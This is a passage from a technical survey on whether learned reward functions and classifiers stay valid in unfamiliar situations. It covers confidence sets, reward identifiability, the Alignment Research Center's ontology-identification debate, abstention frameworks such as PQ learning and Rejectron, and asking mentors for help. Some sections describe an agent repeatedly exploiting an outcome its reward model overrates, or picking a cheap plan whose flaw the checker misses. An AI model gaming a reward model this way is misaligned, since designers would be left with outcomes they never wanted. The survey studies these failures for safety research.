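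The set has to grow when there are more hypotheses. Suppose people rate situations in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and for each rating the class has a function that fits the data and gives x that rating. Each of the 101 ratings must then be in A(x) at least 95% of the time, so A(x) contains about 96 of them on average. A method that ignored the data and returned the whole scale 95% of the time would do equally well. Guaranteed coverage at x is therefore uninformative unless the designers rule out some of these functions before they see any data.

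*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves a version for probabilities. In a region that the training distribution never visits, one can set the probability of any label to any value from 0 to 1 without contradicting that distribution. Several fields exclude the problem by assumption, which causal inference calls positivity and importance sampling calls overlap. (It is also why likelihood-ratio weights become infinite without overlap.)

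This argument is consistent with the guarantees for confidence sets of reward functions, because a method that deletes only contradicted hypotheses keeps both R₁ and R₂. The method gives useful answers about x only to the extent that its hypothesis class was restricted from the start.

### Assumptions that are too weak

Some natural assumptions don't rule out enough. Researchers in domain adaptation study a learner that has labelled cases from an old setting and only unlabelled cases from a new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a standard result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the error in the new setting by the sum of three terms:

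- the error in the old setting
- the discrepancy between the settings, meaning how well the hypotheses in the class can tell their situations apart
- the combined error, over both settings, of the best single hypothesis in the class.

The learner can estimate the first two, but the third depends on labels it doesn't have.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews proofs that covariate shift combined with a small third term is not enough. In the coin game, for example, the correct verdict on each level never changes, and "reach the coin" is right on old and new levels alike, but the old levels give no reason to prefer it to "reach the right end". Covariate shift combined with a small discrepancy can also fail, with an error above one half. If no hypothesis in the class uses the coin's position, none can distinguish the old levels from the new, and none gives the right verdict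 on the new ones.

Overlap alone doesn't restore an exact guarantee either. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, show that if the shift is unknown, prediction sets with guaranteed coverage at a fixed sample size are uninformative. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that for numerical judgements such sets must be infinitely large, unless the designers know either the shift or how judgements depend on situations. Both papers instead aim for coverage that approaches the target as data accumulate, which is reasonable where overlap holds.

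### How much a small class helps

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with only three hypotheses, training data may not identify the true one if the designers can't control which cases the data contain. Suppose each hypothesis answers yes or no to each of infinitely many cases. At least two of the three must agree on any given case. There are only three pairs, so some pair agrees on infinitely many cases. A training set of any size could consist entirely of those cases, and the data would then be the same whichever of the two hypotheses was true.

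A guarantee therefore depends on both the class of hypotheses and the choice of training cases. When both are favourable, familiar cases can settle many unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. If the true rule is an automaton with at most q internal states, the correct answers for all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols determine the answer for every longer string. With ten states, strings of up to 18 symbols are enough. This inference requires knowing a limit on the number of states in advance.

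A learner can also be right when the data don't establish that it is. Suppose one hypothesis assigns "no" to every case, and each of the others assigns "yes" to one case and "no" to the rest. If the truth is "always no" and the learner tries that hypothesis first, it is correct from the beginning. Yet after a million cases with the answer "no", infinitely many of the other hypotheses still fit the data, and a confidence set has to keep them unless there are other grounds for excluding them.

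### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much ambiguity about a reward function remains after unlimited data of various kinds. A transition is a step from one state to another through an action. It is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no run from a permitted starting state can include it.

| Unlimited data | What can still change without affecting the data |
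|---|---|
| Comparisons of any parts of runs, with mistakes that follow the logistic model | Rewards on impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with the same kind of mistakes | Rewards on all unreachable transitions, and bonuses for entering states that the agent pays back on leaving |
| Runs by an expert who chooses better actions with higher probability | All of the above, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, if the average stays the same |

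The frequency of mistakes in comparisons shows how much better one run is than another, so comparisons without mistakes reveal less than the first row describes. In the coin game, no training level lets the character touch a coin mid-level, so complete runs place no constraint on the reward for doing so. Comparing parts of runs could determine that reward, but only if somebody set up a state by hand where the character touches a coin mid-level.

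The freedom in the last row matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's action leads to a dry floor half the time and a wet floor half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, but so does a reward of 3 for dry and −1 for wet, or the reverse. The expert behaves identically under all three. In a building where the action always leads to a wet floor, these rewards give the action a value of 1, −1 and 3 respectively.

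Even a tiny change can have this effect. If the chance of a wet floor rises from 50% to 51%, rewards of 101 for dry and −99 for wet still average 1 in training, but −1 afterwards. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any choice of new average rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function that fits the training data perfectly will produce all of them.

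When the change is small, these examples work only if some rewards are extreme. If the designers knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the one-percentage-point change could alter the average reward by at most 0.2. That limits the loss, although the change could still reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal average rewards.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid. In training the floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The new floor has a good grip. The values below have the effect they describe, if moves to the left get the same values with the opposite sign:

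| | Moving straight right | Moving diagonally right | Average for choosing "right" on the slippery floor | Reward for choosing "right" on the new floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward function | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

An expert trained on the slippery floor goes right under both reward functions, but on the new floor, a robot following the second function goes left. Skalse and Abate prove that if the environment responds differently in even one state, some reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour rank policies in opposite orders. The same is true if the discount rate changes, except where the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

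### Restricting the reward and varying the environment

These results assume that the reward may depend on the outcome of an action. If it depends only on the current state and the action, an action's reward can't be divided among outcomes, and the first result no longer applies. But as Skalse and Abate point out, this solves the problem only if the intended reward has that form.

With such a restriction, data from several environments can settle much more. Earlier work found that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward that transfers. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness.

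The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then builds a confidence set for the weights, which is narrow in directions the demonstrations have revealed and wide in the others. After that, it picks the environment that would add the most information in the wide directions. The guarantee holds only once there is enough information in every direction that the available environments can reveal.

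After n rounds, the value lost in the worst of the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. The same rate applies in any other environment, apart from a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. This guarantee covers new situations, and its assumptions are plausible when engineers already know which features matter. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

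The bias comes from features that the available environments never separate. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not identify the reward needed in another, because the feedback only gives information about feature differences that runs in the first environment can produce. In ordinary coin-game levels, for instance, the coin is at the right end, so feedback on runs reveals only the combined reward for getting the coin and reaching the end.

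### The case against automated ontology identification

Alex Flint and colleagues took a different approach to the limits of extrapolation, in response to a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, about extracting what a powerful predictive model has learned. In the report's main example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show if a security system carries out some plan. A second component, the reporter, reads the model's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?" People can answer such questions for simple plans, but not for plans too complicated for them to follow.

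An ontology is the set of concepts that a model or a person uses to describe the world. Flint and colleagues define an automated ontology identifier as a method that finds a reporter from a finite set of correctly answered easy cases. The reporter must satisfy two conditions:

- It never says yes when the true answer is no, though it may say no when the answer is yes.
- It says yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

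The method may assume that the predictive model is suitable, in the sense that some simple function of its internal computations meets both conditions.

These look like modest demands, but Flint and colleagues argue that one could repeat the procedure:

1. Find a reporter from the easy cases.
2. It says yes to some new cases, and by the first condition it is right about them. Add them to the easy cases.
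3. Train another predictive model, perhaps on different sensor data, and find a reporter from the enlarged set.
4. Continue in this way, and answer yes whenever any of the reporters does. None of them ever says yes wrongly, so the combination doesn't either.

The process gets stuck only when nobody can find another suitable model. If another suitable model always exists until no cases remain, the process can end only with a reporter that answers every case correctly, including those that would force people to rethink what they mean by "diamond".

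Flint and colleagues doubt that familiar cases can settle what is wanted in unfamiliar ones. In their view, how people extend a concept to a strange situation depends on what those people value, and the easy cases contained only answers to factual questions. A method could avoid the problem by stopping before the concept becomes unclear, but they argue that knowing when to stop also requires knowing people's values. They conclude that no such method exists, but acknowledge that they have no proof and haven't shown that the repeated procedure converges.

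### Replies to the argument

Several readers replied that repetition can't create information. They argued that an ideal Bayesian learner would infer at once whatever the easy cases imply about a new case, so retraining it on its own conclusions would add nothing. Flint and colleagues agreed, but answered that repetition might be a slow way to compute the same inference. This doesn't settle the original question of how much the easy cases imply about new ones.

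Another objection was that errors accumulate. One reader imagined a system with 20 on–off switches, which has about a million states, and supposed that half of them are safe. If the reporter adds one state at a time and is wrong once in 1,024 times, the chance that it labels all the safe states without a mistake is below 10⁻²²². Flint and colleagues suggested accepting a yes only when several reporters agree, each using a different kind of sensor. Two independent reporters with 1% error rates would both be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But reporters that learn from the same easy cases may make the same mistakes, as reward models do.

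The procedure could also run forever without reaching the harder cases. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy cases are simple essays below a certain length. A reporter could delete one space from the end of an essay and judge the rest. Each round would settle essays with one more trailing space, which satisfies the second condition every time. Even after infinitely many rounds, the reporter could judge only easy essays followed by blank space. Flint and colleagues accepted that a better condition might require progress on some share of the remaining cases.

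The argument's main weakness is that "at least one new case" is very little progress, and it extends this to all cases by assuming that a suitable model is always available. Another reader noted that this assumption becomes stronger as the range of cases widens. If the range includes cases where the question itself is unclear, there was never much reason to expect a suitable model for them.

### Why ordinary learning survives

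One reader proposed replacing the repetition with the two-worlds argument. If two worlds share all the easy cases but differ on x, a reporter that must never wrongly answer yes has to answer no on x. Flint and colleagues objected that the same reasoning would imply that ordinary image classifiers can't work, though they do. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs could always have been meant to learn some other distinction that fits the same photographs.

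They work because ordinary learning relies on assumptions that the reporter's two conditions don't include. One is that later photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so if two ways of labelling differ enough to matter, the difference is likely to show up in the training data. If they differ on 1% of photographs from that source, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some of those photographs. If they differ on one in a million, the sample probably won't show which is right, but choosing the wrong one causes only one error in a million.

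This reasoning tolerates rare errors, whereas the reporter must never wrongly answer yes. It also needs a restricted class of hypotheses or a preference among them, such as for simple or smooth ones. If every labelling were equally plausible, the labels of 1,000 photographs would give no reason to call the next one a cat. Yang and colleagues describe this kind of success as interpolation, and argue that extrapolation needs further structure connecting the cases a learner has seen to those it hasn't.

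The two-worlds argument thus limits what anyone can guarantee, but a learner that prefers simple hypotheses may well pick the intended reward in most new situations. To turn that into a coverage guarantee, the designers would have to assume that the intended reward is simple by the learner's own measure, and familiar cases can't confirm that assumption.

The same applies to knowing when to stop. *Local Support Learning* (2026) studies how to learn the boundary of the region that data come from. In one example, the data lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier learns to separate them from larger comparison points. A threshold of 1.5 makes no errors in training, but it accepts everything from −10 to 0, where there are no data. The paper concludes that every method that avoids such mistakes relies on something outside the data, such as an assumption about the distribution's shape.

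### Whether there is always an intended reward

Each world so far has had a correct answer at x, even if nobody could infer it, but Flint and colleagues doubt that a correct answer always exists. They describe a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have extended their categories in more than one way, and they chose according to what the categories were for.

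Their other example is an operation that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. All its organs would work, but many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, so the dog could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-imaged diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless. A system that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would need information about why mirror-imaging is different, and the person who supplied the examples might never have heard of left-handed molecules.

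Any owner who understood the operation would reject it, so the intended reward for the dog is clear even though the data don't show it. The foreign pilot's status, however, was open until the organisers decided it. More information about the pilot might have helped them choose, but before they did, there may have been no fact about the pilot's status for a method to discover.

One reply is that the intended function doesn't have to cover every situation. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" for a diamond that somebody has taken apart and rebuilt molecule by molecule, and a planner could look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. A planner that must keep people out of volcanoes doesn't need to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person, because it can aim for outcomes in which the question doesn't arise.

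This is a good answer to the claim that a safe system must resolve every puzzle about human concepts. But the system must still recognise which situations are clear, and the mirror-imaged dog looks clear to someone who checks only its organs. The designers could forbid mirror-imaging, but they would have to anticipate it and every other such case.

### What coverage means when the reward is incomplete

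If the designers' wishes settle the scores of some situations but not others, there is no single function R₀ for a candidate set to contain. There are instead many acceptable completions, which are reward functions that match the designers' wishes wherever those are settled and fill the gaps in a way the designers could later endorse. Coverage could then mean either of two things:

- The candidate set contains at least one acceptable completion.
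- The candidate set contains all of them.

The weaker version is enough for a plan that stays within settled situations, because the plan has the same value under every acceptable completion. A small risk of leaving them is also manageable. Suppose a plan leaves settled situations with probability p, and the total reward of a run is always between 0 and B. The plan's values under any two acceptable completions differ by at most pB, so its worst-case value over the candidate set, minus pB, is still a valid lower bound. With p = 1% and B = 10, the correction is only 0.1. However, the agent has to know p, which requires knowing where the settled situations end.

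The stronger version protects plans that go further. Suppose the designers of the coin game never considered whether they cared about the coin or the right end, and could come to endorse either goal. A candidate set with both functions leads to the detour by the coin, which is acceptable whatever they decide. A set with only "reach the right end" has coverage in the weaker sense but leads to the straight run, which is worthless if they decide they wanted the coin.

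## Can abstaining or asking replace coverage?

When the data leave several answers open in a new situation, a system that has to answer will sometimes get it wrong. It may do better if it can refuse to answer, ask a person first, or answer and learn from its mistakes. Some guarantees for systems with these options hold even when old and new situations don't overlap at all.

### Refusing individual cases

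Researchers have studied classifiers that can refuse a case since the 1950s, but mostly for new cases from the same source as the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop this restriction. Their framework, PQ learning, takes its name from two distributions: P produces the familiar cases and Q the new ones. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of cases that h may classify, and refuses all others. Whatever P and Q are, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

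(share of P's cases refused) + (share of Q's cases answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

For example, suppose the correct label is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it. If the training cases include a "yes", the learner can refuse to answer between the outermost "yes" and the nearest "no" on each side, and answer everywhere else without error.

If every training case is a "no", the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training cases. To rule out all errors, the learner would have to refuse every case in every gap. Instead, it can count the unlabelled new cases in each gap, refuse those in any gap with more than k, and answer "no" to the rest. The interval contains no training case, so it lies within a single gap, and the learner makes at most k errors on the new cases.

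Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of functions:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that fits all the labelled cases. At first, S contains every case.
2. Search the class for a rival that also fits all the labelled cases but disagrees with h on as many as possible of the new cases still in S.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new cases, remove from S every case on which they disagree, and go back to step 2.
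4. Otherwise, stop.

The correct function is in the class and fits the labelled cases, so it is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new cases and S still contained them, the algorithm would have found this rival and continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds and the algorithm finds few rivals. Every rival agrees with h on all the labelled cases. If the class is simple, these few rivals are therefore unlikely to disagree with h on many fresh cases from P, so S probably keeps most of those cases.

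The error rate depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With n labelled and n unlabelled cases, Rejectron refuses at most a share ε* of familiar cases and errs on at most 2ε* of new ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals and δ = 0.05, a million cases of each kind limit refusals to 1.5% and errors to 3.1%. With 10,000 of each, the limits are 13% and 26%.

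Halving the error here takes about four times the data, compared with about twice for ordinary learning without distribution shift, where the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant and logarithmic factors, even with unlimited unlabelled cases.

### How much the learner refuses

The definition limits refusals of familiar cases but not of new ones. For new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

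(share of Q's cases refused) ≤ (share of P's cases refused) + (total variation distance between P and Q).

If the learner refuses 1.5% of familiar cases and the distance between the familiar and new distributions is 0.05, it refuses at most 6.5% of new cases. If the distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the learner may refuse every new case.

In the coin game, suppose the class contains "reach the coin" and "reach the right end", and people have labelled runs on ordinary levels. The coin has moved on all the new levels, and 40% of the new runs reach the right end without reaching the coin. The others achieve both goals or neither. If Rejectron starts with "reach the right end", it abstains on the 40% where "reach the coin" disagrees and labels the other 60% correctly.

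This is better than the weighted conformal method, which returned both labels for every run on such levels. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases, but Rejectron does better because its class is small and the hypotheses in it agree on many new runs. If the class contained every possible function, it would include one that disagreed with any given answer on the new levels, so Rejectron would abstain on nearly all of them.

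The guarantee also allows errors on rare cases. If only 1% of the new levels had a moved coin and ε were 2%, "reach the coin" would disagree with h too rarely to exceed ε, so Rejectron would stop without refusing any levels.

PQ learning assumes that the correct label of each case never changes and that the correct function belongs to a known class. If no hypothesis in the class used the coin's position, Rejectron would find no rival and would label every run to the right end a success. The guarantee also weakens when the correct function is only close to the class. If the best function in the class has an error rate of up to η on both old and new cases, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

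### Capital letters and repeated mistakes

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters, then created two sets of new images. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first set was capitals, and the rest of the second was copies of a few images that a classifier had got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed.

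Instead of running Rejectron in full, they trained a second classifier to tell new images from training images, and refused to classify the images it most confidently identified as new. With a suitable cut-off, this method refused few familiar images and left few errors among the new images it accepted.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns what to refuse from the training data alone:

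| Images | Share that SelectiveNet refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Half near-copies of mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, but a method that decides what to refuse before it sees the new cases can't protect against a mistake that someone finds and repeats thousands of times. An agent can likewise find one outcome that its reward model overrates and keep returning to it. One version of Rejectron's guarantee covers this situation by limiting errors on any batch of new cases, even one that an adversary chose after studying h.

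That protection ends once the agent optimises over the accepted cases. Suppose the batch contains 1,000 plans and ε is 2%, so up to 20 plans may be mislabelled. If the agent then chooses the cheapest plan that h labels acceptable, it may well choose one of those 20, because the shortcut that makes a plan cheap may be the flaw that h fails to detect.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole setting

Rejectron's search for rivals is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) therefore proposed a coarser framework, often called TDS learning. The learner sees the same data as in PQ learning, but it either rejects the whole new distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier with low error on it. It must accept if the old and new distributions are identical. For a robot that moves from a warehouse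 to a hospital, the learner returns either a classifier with low error in the hospital or a warning that it can't guarantee one.

This approach led to efficient algorithms for halfspaces, which separate "yes" from "no" by a flat boundary, when the training data follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. But Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the early algorithms could reject a whole test set because of a tiny shift. They developed versions that tolerate moderate shifts, along with the first efficient PQ learners for several classes.

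A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner, by rejecting the new setting if it refuses too many of its cases. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the reverse is also possible when the training distribution is arbitrary:

1. Run the TDS learner on the old and new cases. If it accepts, use its classifier everywhere.
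2. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between old and new cases. Turn this into a test that guesses, slightly better than chance, whether a single case is old or new.
3. Use such tests to divide the cases into regions, and run the TDS learner again within them. Continue until, in each region, the learner accepts, nearly all the cases are new, or nearly all are old.
4. Refuse the regions where nearly all cases are new. Where nearly all are old, any answer will do, since new cases seldom fall there.

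Earlier hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to TDS learning too. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every training distribution would also solve a problem that researchers have long considered intractable. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently from any training distribution if it can ask people to label cases it chooses before it sees the new ones.

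Most of this work concerns yes-or-no labels, whereas a reward function gives numbers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to numerical scores, including those computed by neural networks. The extension still requires assumptions about the training distribution and a limit on how extreme the correct scores can be in the new setting.

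### When the correct function is outside the class

If no function in the class is exactly right, the guarantees depend on λ, the best single function's combined error in the old and new settings. For instance, the guarantee in the 2025 work on neural networks limits error in the new setting to the sum of λ, the lowest error the class can achieve on the training distribution, and ε. Ben-David and colleagues' bound also includes λ.

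*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the training error term by changing the learner's objective. For every function f in the class, the learner's classifier h must disagree with f on new cases at most as often as f is wrong on old cases, plus a small margin. The learner can check this without labels for the new cases. Let f be the function that achieves λ. The error rate of h on new cases is at most the rate at which h disagrees with f there plus f's own error rate there. Since the disagreement rate is at most f's error rate on old cases plus the margin, h's error rate on new cases is at most λ plus the margin.

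The λ term remains, and the learner still can't estimate it without labels from the new setting. In the coin game, suppose the class contains only "reach the right end". Its error is 0 on ordinary levels and 40% on the new ones, so λ is 40%. The guarantee is true, but the labelled data gives the learner no reason to think λ is more than 0.

The corresponding result for PQ learning comes from Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. If the learner may refuse a share η of familiar cases, the share of new cases that it answers wrongly is at most

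λ_new + (λ_old + lowest training error in the class) ÷ η + ε,

where λ_old and λ_new are the old and new parts of λ. If each of the three errors is 1%, the limit is about 21% when η is 10% and about 5% when η is 50%. Refusing more familiar cases therefore helps with the errors that already appear in training, but not with λ_new, which is where a missing hypothesis such as "reach the coin" does its damage.

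### Asking before answering

PQ learning needs a batch of new cases before it answers any of them, which doesn't suit an agent that meets situations one at a time. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that can reply "I don't know" to any case, after which it sees the correct answer. The probability that any answer it gives during a run is wrong by more than a set tolerance must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit, whatever cases arrive. The cases may depend on the learner's own behaviour, so the framework allows for shifts that an agent causes.

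With a finite class and error-free answers, the learner can keep every hypothesis that no answer has contradicted. If the remaining hypotheses agree about a case, the learner gives the answer they share. Otherwise it asks, and each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a class of K hypotheses needs at most K − 1 questions.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. Who these two people are is unknown. With 20 regulars, about a million groups could turn up on a given night, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses about who the two are, so learning to predict every fight takes at most 379 questions.

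If the correct function is a weighted sum of d known features and answers are free of noise, d questions are enough. In the earlier example, a run earns a points for getting the coin and b for reaching the right end, both unknown, and the learner can infer only a + b from scores on ordinary levels. It can then score any run that achieves both goals, wherever the coin is, and it can tell that the data don't determine the score of a run that gets only the coin. Asking for the score of one such run gives it a, and therefore b.

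Other problems take many more questions. If people disagree about a case, the learner may need to estimate what share of them would approve. Li and colleagues' formula requires 185 independent verdicts for an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The ban on errors can also greatly increase the number of questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when certain features are all present, and the learner doesn't know which of 40 features matter. A learner allowed to guess and learn from its mistakes makes at most 41, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of a million questions.

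This framework also assumes that the correct function is in the class. If it isn't, the limit on questions still holds, but the learner's predictions can be wrong. The learner might discover this when an answer contradicts all its remaining hypotheses, but it only asks when those hypotheses disagree. If they all depend on the right end and agree about its value, the learner never asks about a missed coin. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes the assumption.

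### Learning from errors afterwards

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about a class or about how the data change. Their method predicts first and then sees the correct judgement of every case. Let α be the target error rate and α_t the error rate that the method uses to build the prediction set for case t. Let err_t be 1 if that set misses the correct judgement and 0 otherwise. The update is

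α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a step size, 0.005 in their experiments. With a 10% target, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005.

A short argument shows that the long-run error rate approaches α:

1. If α_t falls below 0, the prediction set contains every answer. It can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty. It must miss, so α_t falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
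2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ × (Tα − number of misses).
3. Since α_{T+1} stays within fixed limits, the number of misses can't drift far from Tα. The observed error rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (Tγ).

If α₁ and α are both 0.1 and γ is 0.005, this limit is 181/T, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and less than 2 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. A version with a fixed α_t failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90% coverage. It also performed well on the other 11 stocks they examined.

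The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictions are. A method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, would achieve the same long-run coverage rate. Barber and Tibshirani call this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the stream.

In the coin game, suppose every tenth run reaches the right end without the coin, and all the others collect both. The model predicts "success" each time, and the designers keep using calibration scores from ordinary levels, which are all 0. The stream then repeats the following cycle:

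| Run | Correct judgement | Prediction set | α_t before the run | Change in α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | success | {success} | rises from 0.1000 to 0.1040 | +0.0005 each time |
| 10 | failure | {success} | 0.1045 | −0.0045 |

After the tenth run, α_t is back at 0.1000. The overall error rate is exactly 10%, as the theorem guarantees, but the set is wrong on every run that misses the coin. People correct the mistake each time, but the method uses their corrections only to adjust the overall error rate. If only 1% of runs missed the coin, the overall error rate would be below 10%, so α_t would keep rising. After about 2,000 runs, the method would start to return empty sets on ordinary runs as well.

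Now suppose every run from some point on misses the coin. If α_t starts at 0.1, it falls below 0 after 23 errors in a row, and while it is below 0 the set is certain to contain both labels. Even after that, about one set in ten is wrong in the long run.

An agent that keeps reward hypotheses can learn more from the same feedback. One correct verdict on a run that misses the coin eliminates "reach the right end". If "reach the coin" is in the candidate set, the agent can then score all later runs correctly.

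### Irreversible errors

A low average error rate is enough in some settings. *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. A robot that missorts 23 parcels can sort them again. But if a medical robot injures a patient early on, a low average error rate over the next 10,000 decisions doesn't undo the injury.

Asking can prevent a first error only if the agent asks before it acts. Li and colleagues developed their framework partly for exploration, where "I don't know" is a reason to try something. In their route-finding example, the agent provisionally assumes that an unfamiliar road adds nothing to the total it is minimizing, so it tries the road and learns what it actually adds. This is an efficient way to learn about roads, but a robot that treated lava the same way would be destroyed.

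*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable errors. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall result is the product of these chances. A 99.9% chance in every round gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions.

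Plaut and colleagues prove that in general, an agent either asks a mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in the standard online setting, where mistakes are recoverable, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its shortfall relative to the mentor approach zero over time.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts on its own when its current state is close to states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. It never observes the true probability of catastrophe, so its only feedback is the mentor's answers. This rule doesn't require a list of reward hypotheses, but it does require a distance measure that reflects what matters. If the agent's description of a level leaves out the coin's position, a level with a moved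 coin can look identical to an ordinary one, and the agent won't ask. A hypothesis class built on that description would also leave out "reach the coin".

### Safe defaults and capable judges

Refusing to act helps only if what happens next is acceptable. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert and then act in an environment that responds differently. Such an agent can stop and hand over to the expert, which works if the expert is available and can still rescue the situation. A delivery robot can usually wait in an empty aisle, but waiting may do serious harm if it is carrying blood to an operating theatre.

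Stopping is therefore a policy that the agent can compare with the others. In the coin game, suppose that stopping to wait for a person is worth 4 under both reward hypotheses. The straight run has a worst case of 0 and the detour by the coin has a worst case of 7, so the worst-case rule ranks the detour first, waiting second and the straight run last. An agent that refused whenever its hypotheses gave different scores would reject the detour too, because its scores are 10 and 7. Disagreement is a good reason to stop only when no available policy does well enough under every hypothesis. This comparison assumes that the value of 4 is right. Waiting could be worth much less if the intended reward is missing from the candidate set.

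Asking people has a similar limitation, because they must be able to judge the new case, and they may overlook a coin that is too small to see in a video. Two hypotheses that disagree can help by showing people what to look for. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, suggested showing a picture of success under each one. But if the designers haven't yet decided what they want in a case, an answer may reflect a hasty decision instead of a considered preference.

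If someone mistakenly labels a run that missed the coin as a success, a learner that eliminates contradicted hypotheses deletes "reach the coin". Only "reach the right end" is left, so the learner has no reason to ask again.
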